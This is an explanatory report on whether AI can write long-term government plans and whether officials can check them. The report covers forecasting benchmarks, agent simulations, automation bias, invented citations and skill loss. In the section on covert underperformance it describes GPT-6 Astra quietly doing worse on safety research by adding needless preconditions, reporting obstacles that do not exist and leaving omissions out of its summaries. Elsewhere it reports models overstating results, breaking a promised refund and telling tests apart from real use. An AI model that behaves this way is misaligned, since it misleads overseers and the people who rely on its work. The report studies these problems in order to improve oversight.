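ForecastBench, a test run by a research group, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its "dataset" questions are generated automatically from records such as economic statistics and share prices. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and are more often about one-off events that require judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from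 the superforecasters overall and ranked slightly above them on market questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had probably matched the superforecasters overall too.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, which weakens the comparison. The institute uses statistics to estimate how well they would have done on later questions, and that estimate gets less reliable every month.

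Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, has objected to claims that AI forecasts as well as they do. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, compared Brier scores on market questions. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. The superforecasters scored about 0.039 and the best AI 0.059, which is roughly the difference between always giving the right answer an 80 per cent chance and always giving it 76 per cent. Cassi AI's system closed this gap within three months.

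Good Judgment made a more lasting point in July. *Not So Fast* argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even on unimportant news. The firm has an obvious commercial interest in the dispute, and Metaculus's contests, which use current forecasts from both sides, have since given much the same result as ForecastBench. But a ministry that wants to know how many wells will fail next summer has no market price to start from, so an AI system that does well partly by reading prices may do worse there.

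Even if AI only matches the best forecasters, a planner gains a lot, because AI forecasts are much cheaper. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, notes that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. The water ministry could never hire such a team to update 500 forecasts every Monday, but it could use an AI system. The claim that AI does better than most officials at forecasting a few months ahead is well supported. Tetlock's political experts, after all, did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance.

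### The forecasts a plan depends on

All the Metaculus questions had answers within a few months, and forecasting habits that work over that period may fail over a ten-year plan. For example, Metaculus instructs its own bots to give extra weight to things staying as they are, because the world usually changes slowly. If the aquifer is falling by 90 centimetres a year, "no big change" is a good forecast for the spring but a bad one for the end of the plan, when the water will be nine metres lower.

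Nobody knows how accurate AI systems are ten years ahead. Language models have not existed long enough for their ten-year forecasts to be checked, and the best study of 25-year forecasts that Astral Codex Ten mentions covers only people. AI developers can try to test a system sooner by giving it only the data available at some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened. Human forecasters can't be tested this way. Hindustan Times describes how companies use this method to improve their systems.

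Long forecasts are harder to test on past events. A ten-year forecast made from 2016 is a fair test only if the model's training data contains nothing about the years since, and today's models were trained on text that describes those years in detail. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI. A developer could get close by training a model only on old documents, but that would leave much less training data.

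Planners also want conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they do something, such as what farm incomes will be if the ministry buys out pumping rights. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that AI is probably still behind the best human forecasters on such questions, and that they expect gradual improvement. They are preparing a new test.

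Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose a country has 100 farming districts, 20 of them in drought. During a drought, governments are more likely to buy out pumping rights and farm incomes are more likely to fall. Suppose also that a buy-out has no effect on incomes.

| | Districts with a buy-out | Incomes fell | Districts without a buy-out | Incomes fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
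| In drought | 16 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Not in drought | 8 | 2 | 72 | 18 |
| Total | 24 | 14 (58%) | 76 | 21 (28%) |

A forecaster who learned from these districts would correctly predict a 58 per cent chance of falling incomes in a district with a buy-out and 28 per cent in a district without one. A minister who read these numbers would think the buy-out doubled the risk. But the risk is 75 per cent in a drought and 25 per cent otherwise, with or without a buy-out.

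The remedy is to compare districts that are alike in everything except the buy-out. Holding ten yes-or-no factors constant means forecasting 1,024 combinations, which is impractical for a person but takes an AI system little effort. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company already tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works. Researchers at the institute plan to test it using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Unlike a government, they can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

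Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress year after year, according to Astral Codex Ten. It cites the summer of 2026, when leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. Forecasters who rely on past rates of change will tend to underestimate progress when it speeds up. That could matter for the water plan if AI research makes desalination much cheaper in year four.

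### Acting under delay and feedback

Planners, unlike forecasters, have to deal with the results of their own earlier decisions. The beer distribution game, a supply-chain simulation, tests this well because human players keep forgetting the beer they have already ordered. In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an article for Harvard Business Review, Carol Long, David Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) had AI agents run the whole supply chain. In the best set-up, costs were up to 67 per cent lower than for teams of students. The results depended heavily on the choice of model and on the rules and information the researchers gave the agents.

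This is good evidence that AI agents can handle delays better than untrained people. But Sterman's one-line ordering rule cut his players' costs by about 90 per cent in 1987. The two experiments had different players and settings, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a ministry with a well-understood problem of this type may get more from a good formula than from an AI agent, though the agent could use the formula too.

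*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how well language models run a simulated vending machine business, a long task with few rules. Each model started with $500 and had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, while the one person who tried ended with $844. In its worst run, the model ended with $476, less than it started with. In another, it acted as if it had closed the business and, when the daily fee continued, tried to report the charge to the FBI.

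A country gets only one run, so a planner that does well on average but occasionally loses track of what is going on would be a poor choice. The failures didn't seem to start when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory might not have prevented them.

Models have become steadier since. In November 2025 Andon Labs, the company behind the test, released a harder version that lasts a simulated year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500, and in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, though no human has set a score for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it promised a customer a refund that it never paid. An AI water planner given a single target might break promises to farmers in the same way.

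The American Air Force compared people and AI more directly in a series of experiments in 2025, in which officers and AI tools each proposed responses to simulated battle problems. The officers took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically sound. The best AI tool was up to 90 per cent faster, and 97 per cent of its options met that standard. In an earlier round, the tools had produced options in about ten seconds, but Major General Robert Claude said not all of those options were workable.

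Those problems were tactical, with a known goal and a limited set of aircraft and weapons. AI systems have done less well at strategy. Denzel's staff in Japan found that language models kept producing accounts of the command's purpose that were neat but failed somewhere. Kenneth Payne (2026), a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. This result doesn't support delegating strategy to these models, but because no people played the same games, it also doesn't show that human leaders would have been more careful.

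### What general tests of ability add

Tests of general ability matter here because they use newer models than the studies of policy work do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

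Six more doublings would take less than two years and bring the horizon to about 1,700 hours, roughly a year of one analyst's work. Even a horizon that long wouldn't show that an AI system could write the water plan alone, because METR's tasks are largely about software and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that METR can check. A model also fails half the tasks at its horizon. That failure rate is tolerable when a programmer can see that the software doesn't run and ask for another attempt, but much worse when nobody can tell a failed plan from a good one.

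The Remote Labor Index covers more varied work. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That rise is evidence that AI can do professional work that has no answer key.

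AI systems have done worse when they had to invent something new. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a method of training AI as good as one that people had recently developed. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of that method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence of invention.

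Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI could catch this by running the methods, but if a planning system overstated how much water its leak repairs would save, the ministry might not find out until year four.

Planners also need a system that declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. The firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and measures how often they answer wrongly rather than decline, among the questions they don't get right. In the table, a hypothetical ministry asks 1,000 questions and each model gets 700 right. The last column shows how many of the other 300 it would answer wrongly at the rate the firm measured.

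| Model | Date of result | Share guessed when it didn't know | Wrong answers out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | November 2026 | 59% | 177 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | October 2026 | 50% | 150 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | October 2026 | 11% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% | 12 |

Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in the world for overall ability that November, so a ministry that chose a model for its overall ability could end up with one of the models most prone to guessing. Models guess less when they are given the right documents, but invented references have still appeared in official documents. A wrong figure for an aquifer's capacity could affect every later step of a plan.

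### Checkable and open-ended tasks

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if somebody can confirm the answer fairly quickly. For example, anyone can test whether a program runs, and a forecast of April's petrol price can be checked in May. An open-ended task has no agreed answer to check against. All three still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

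One likely cause is how developers train models. A model can try thousands of mathematics problems and learn from each one when software can score its attempts automatically, but it cannot practise on thousands of national water plans and see the result of each.

The evidence for the chasm is mixed. Models have almost caught up with the Pros on questions that have clear answers, but Epoch AI's invention test fits the pattern less well than it first appears, because a program could score those results too. The Remote Labor Index is evidence against the chasm, since people have to judge the work and AI has improved a great deal at it. METR also found that models were getting better at tasks that are hard to score. The chasm may therefore be closing for work that a client can inspect on delivery, such as an animation or a floor plan, but a client can't inspect a ten-year plan that way because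 most of what matters about it hasn't happened yet.

A national plan is open-ended as a whole, but some of its parts are checkable, and they become checkable at very different times.

| Part of the water plan | When the ministry could check it | What it would check |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of ten thousand letters | Within days | A random sample of the letters |
| Forecast of demand next summer | Within a year | The meter readings |
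| Savings from repairing the mains | In about four years | Leakage in repaired and unrepaired districts |
| Effect of the buy-out on farm towns | In five to ten years | Similar towns without a buy-out, if there are any |
| Whether the buy-out was the best choice | Perhaps never | Plans that nobody carried out |

AI's strongest results come from tasks like those in the first two rows. Supporters of delegation need evidence about the last two, but almost none exists. No published study seems to have compared an AI system's full national plan with one written by a team of officials for the same problem, using judges who didn't know which was which. Nor has anyone shown that a country or region did better over several years because an AI system wrote its plan.

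Most of the human comparisons also test an AI system against people working without one, so they can't show whether the system plans better alone than officials do with its advice. The beer game test compared AI with students and the vending machine test compared it with one volunteer, none of whom had an AI adviser.

Simulations could fill part of the gap soon. Researchers could ask officials, an AI system, and officials with an AI adviser to run the same imaginary region for ten simulated years, as Dörner's participants ran Lohhausen. They could repeat the test a hundred times and examine the worst results as well as the average. The test would still measure success only in a simulated world, where farmers behave as the programmers assumed they would. A ministry could also run a real trial, using AI-written plans in randomly chosen districts and officials' plans in the rest.

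Testing an AI-written plan by carrying it out would take years, and models change much faster than that. METR's figures imply that their time horizon doubles more than three times a year. If a ministry adopted an AI-written plan now and judged it in 2036, it would learn how good a 2026 model was at planning, long after everyone had stopped using that model.

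## Whether officials can still check the plans they rely on

Supporters of delegation say that officials cannot work through all the material behind a strategic plan. If so, those officials may also be unable to tell a good AI-written plan from a bad one. A water minister without time to read the engineering studies would also lack time to check the plan against them. The same problem arises when AI only advises, because someone must still recognise bad advice.

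Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while with pencil and paper, but confirming that 89 × 97 works takes one multiplication. Some parts of a plan are like this, so officials could oversee them even if they could never have written them. Other parts are not much easier to check than to write.

### What officials can check

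Sources, arithmetic and stated assumptions are fairly easy to check. An official can read a cited study to see whether it supports the plan's claim, add up the costs, or ask an engineer whether repairs could halve the leakage.

Sometimes it is even easy to check that a plan is the cheapest. Suppose the ministry needs another 60 million cubic metres of water a year, and an AI system recommends this mix:

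| Source | Cost per cubic metre | Most it can supply | Amount in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the mains | $0.20 | 20 million | 20 million |
| Buying pumping rights | $0.50 | 30 million | 30 million |
| Desalination | $1.50 | 50 million | 10 million |

The total is $34 million a year. No other mix of these three sources costs less, because the plan uses all the water from the two cheapest before using desalination. But the table does not show that the system left out recycling the capital's waste water, which could supply 10 million cubic metres at $0.80 per cubic metre and cut the total to $27 million. An official would notice the omission only by already knowing about recycling or by looking for alternatives, which is a large part of planning.

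Officials also can't check a plan's long-run effects in advance, so a plan can pass every check they can make and still be bad.

Easy checks also take a long time when there are many of them. If an AI system produces a plan with 3,000 references and each takes ten minutes to look up, one person needs 500 hours to check them all, or about three months of full-time work.

### How people review AI suggestions

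People who can check an AI system's work may still check it poorly. They may overrely on the system, which means accepting its output more often than its accuracy warrants. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people review figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure described as correct "according to the AI", and had to accept or reject each figure. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves and planted the errors. They scored each person on seven of the tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

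Reviewers caught 82 per cent of the errors from mistyped digits and about 77 per cent of those from using the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Overall, they judged about two-thirds of the tables correctly, compared with the half expected from guessing.

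The researchers offered half the reviewers a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no real difference. The bonus was only 75 pence, so a larger one might have worked. They also required some reviewers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These reviewers rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. A ministry could accidentally bias its officials toward accepting an AI system's figures in the same way if they had to justify in writing changing a figure but not accepting it.

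Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite this trial in their discussion of automation bias in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The trial is good evidence that reviewers miss errors of understanding, but weaker evidence about why. Everyone in the trial saw a suggestion, so nobody knows how many mistakes the same people would have made without one, and they may have made mistakes simply because the rules were hard.

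The reviewers were also ordinary people doing an unfamiliar job online. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks like their real work, researchers found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

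Experts may still overlook what a system leaves out. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), clinicians marked medical terms in patients' notes, some of them with suggestions already filled in. They accepted more than 99 per cent of the fully correct suggestions. When a suggestion marked the right words but gave them the wrong label, the typical clinician accepted it only 17 per cent of the time. But clinicians who had suggestions added fewer terms of their own, though they reported the opposite in a survey afterwards. A water official might similarly correct an AI system's four options without thinking of one it left out.

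#### Civil servants and cadets

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested automation bias in government decisions with three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's.

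In the second experiment, however, members of the public followed advice selectively. They were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They may have been unusually alert to such bias, having taken part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. In planning, a minister who already thinks farmers waste water could similarly accept a forecast that supports this belief and send back one that doesn't.

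*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

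In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. If we count only the trials where the advice was wrong, and adjust for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the AI had been extensively tested, while this made almost no difference to the public.

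The comparison doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience of AI. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice rounds against the public's 52 per cent. But the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

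Cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and the public in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues point out that some of these people may just have been confident in their first answer. But rejecting good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice. They give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected a computer's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. A ministry that trained its officials only to be suspicious of AI could reject its best forecasts.

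### What a partial review leaves behind

A reviewer can catch most of a plan's errors and still leave the plan with a mistake in it. Suppose a water plan depends on 200 assumptions, such as the price of cotton and the working life of a pump, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. On average, four will be wrong. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors, each assumption has a 0.8 per cent chance of being wrong and getting through (2 per cent × 40 per cent). The chance that all 200 are right after the review is

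(1 − 0.008)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20

So about four plans in five would still contain at least one error. The result depends heavily on how good the reviewer is:

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Chance of an error-free plan |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 31% | 6% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 82% | 49% |
| 90% | 67% |

The 31 and 82 per cent rows use the catch rates that Beck and colleagues found for errors of understanding and mistyped digits.

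A better AI system might not improve these odds. Suppose a new model halves the error rate to 1 per cent, but the reviewer comes to trust it and catches only 20 per cent of its errors. Each assumption still has a 0.8 per cent chance of being wrong and going undetected. Such complacency is a real risk. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied.

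However, many of the errors would be harmless. If a pump lasts 19 years instead of 20, the comparison between the buy-out of pumping rights and the reservoir probably barely changes. Officials can change one assumption at a time and see whether the ranking of the options changes. If only 20 of the 200 assumptions can change the ranking, the reviewer can spend ten times as long on each. If the reviewer then catches 95 per cent of the errors among those 20, there is a 98 per cent chance that all 20 end up correct. Concentrating on these assumptions is probably the best use of a reviewer's time, though it misses assumptions that matter only in combination and those that nobody wrote down.

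### Invented references in official documents

The AI errors that have embarrassed governments so far were much easier to catch than a bad assumption about pumps. Language models sometimes cite works that don't exist, and a reviewer can usually catch a fake citation with a quick search.

In May 2025 the US government published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that several of the studies it cited did not exist, and an epidemiologist said she had not written a paper that the report credited to her. Some of the report's links contained traces of OpenAI's software. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version.

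The education accord that the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released that August is closer to strategic planning because it was a ten-year plan for schools and universities. The broadcaster CBC reported that the accord, which included advice to the province on using AI ethically, contained at least 15 references to sources that did not seem to exist. One was a made-up film used as an example in a university's guide to writing references.

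The consulting firm Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a review of the automated system that penalises welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found that the review cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a judge in the court case that had ended Robodebt. Deloitte disclosed in a revised version that it had used a language model. It agreed to repay part of the fee but stood by its recommendations. In 2026 news organisations also reported invented references in South Africa's draft national policy on AI.

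Invented references show that nobody looked up those sources before publication, although the plan's recommendations may still be right. The American, Canadian and Australian documents all passed through organisations with plenty of staff, yet outsiders found the errors. Overload may be part of the reason, but a one-minute search is within human cognitive limits. More likely, each person assumed somebody else had checked the references.

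Outsiders could find the errors only because these documents were public. A defence ministry keeps many of its plans secret, so it depends much more on its own checks. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence has no central record of AI use in these documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. If the ministry learned that one model kept making a certain kind of mistake, it would have no central list of the documents to re-examine.

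The Russian news site aif.ru reported in December 2026 that The Telegraph had run 260 recent British government publications through a program that detects AI-written text. The program classed 7 per cent of them, or about 18, as wholly or partly written by AI, and estimated that AI wrote 85 per cent of one Ministry of Defence report. Such programs make mistakes, and their results don't show how much of the AI's text officials checked.

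### Covert underperformance

Reviewers also have to watch for work that a system could have done but didn't. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some AI safety research without disclosing it, which the company called covert underperformance. According to the company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, staff noticed that the model kept adding unnecessary preconditions, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. OpenAI's automated monitors did not flag this as misbehaviour.

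To measure the effect, OpenAI wrote pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

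IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the findings, says the gap was still 5 percentage points when OpenAI excluded every attempt in which the model openly refused. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every attempt in which the model's written reasoning expressed any ethical doubt. In one case, the model left out part of the data a researcher had asked for and decided not to mention this in its summary. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, and thought excessive caution was the most likely explanation. Instructing the model to be careful widened the gap by half.

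OpenAI tested programming, not government planning, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a water ministry. But the ministry would find the same behaviour hard to detect. Suppose a model's training makes it less helpful with anything that resembles taking people's property. It might analyse the compulsory purchase of pumping rights less thoroughly than the other options and report legal obstacles that don't exist. The minister would conclude that compulsory purchase was impractical and never learn that the analysis was poor. A reviewer who checked every sentence in the plan for errors might find the false obstacles but miss the weaker analysis.

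Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A model planning a reservoir could give officials a confident schedule that leaves out unstable rock already identified beneath the site.

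### Loss of skill

Officials check plans partly by using what they learned from writing earlier ones. An engineer who has worked out the cost of a dozen reservoirs will notice when the estimate for the thirteenth looks too low. If AI systems write the plans for ten years, that engineer will be out of practice, and engineers who joined during that time will never have had the experience.

The best recent evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent of the time in the months afterwards. That is a large drop in a short time, but the researchers did not assign patients or doctors at random, so differences between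 the patients may explain some of it.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), researchers working with Anthropic, ran a randomised experiment on learning. They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming tool and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code.

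Neither study involved planners or lasted for years. Doctors also perform bowel examinations every week, so their skills may respond to a change much faster than those of officials who write one plan a decade. Those officials have less practice to lose, but their ministry also has fewer chances to notice if they have lost the skill, because it won't find out whether they can still plan until the AI system fails or the minister rejects its plan.

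### Ways to keep plans checkable

A second AI model can review far more than a person can. It could look up all 3,000 references overnight, redo the arithmetic and propose options the first model left out. At OpenAI, a project that had stalled for days with GPT-6 Astra moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. This suggests that comparing models can also reveal when one is covertly underperforming.

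The benefit depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. In the example with 200 assumptions, a second reviewer who also caught 60 per cent of errors, independently of the first, would raise the chance of an error-free plan from 20 to 53 per cent. If the second caught only one in five of the errors the first missed, the chance would be 28 per cent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models were both wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A ministry should therefore have the second model write its own plan before seeing the first, and should still use people to check the most important assumptions.

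The ministry can also measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in a draft, as Beck and colleagues did. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags to keep security staff alert. If reviewers find six of ten planted errors, along with three real ones, they are probably catching about 60 per cent. That would mean the draft had about five real errors, and about two are still there. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones, since reviewers who are good at spotting swapped digits may be poor at spotting a misunderstood rule.

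#### Recorded forecasts and staged adoption

The ministry can check a plan's claims about the future by publishing forecasts with the plan and scoring them as results come in. Suppose the system makes 40 separate forecasts for the first year and gives each an 80 per cent chance of coming true. About 32 should come true, though chance could easily produce any number from 27 to 37. If only 22 did, the ministry would know within a year that the system was overconfident. Recording the forecasts in advance also stops anyone from quietly rewriting them later. But success in the first year is only weak evidence that forecasts for year nine will be accurate, especially if a threshold lies in between.

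Staged adoption means giving a system more responsibility only as it builds a good record. The ministry might let it summarise letters for a year, then forecast demand, and later draft options for one district. This limits the damage from early mistakes, and officials can still take the work back. However, a good record at summarising letters is weak evidence that the system can rank reservoirs well, so each stage needs its own test. The supplier may also replace the model halfway through.

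Some models also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish between tests and real use. A trial in one district is better evidence if the system receives the same instructions and documents as in ordinary work, with nothing to mark it as a trial.

#### Officials who plan without AI

None of these methods works for long without people who know how to plan. Officials have to decide which errors to plant, judge whether a missing option is worth adding and choose between two models that disagree. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem. In 2013 the American regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it was concerned that constant use of the autopilot could weaken their skills.

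Each year, the water ministry could have a small team plan one district without AI, changing the district and some of the team's members each time. An AI system would plan the same district separately, and outside experts would compare the two plans without knowing which was which. The team would cost money and would often produce the worse plan. But its members would practise every year instead of once a decade, and reviewers could start by checking where the two plans differ.

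If the team needed four months for the exercise in the first year and nine in the fifth, or could no longer finish it without help, the ministry would find out while it could still hire and train more planners.
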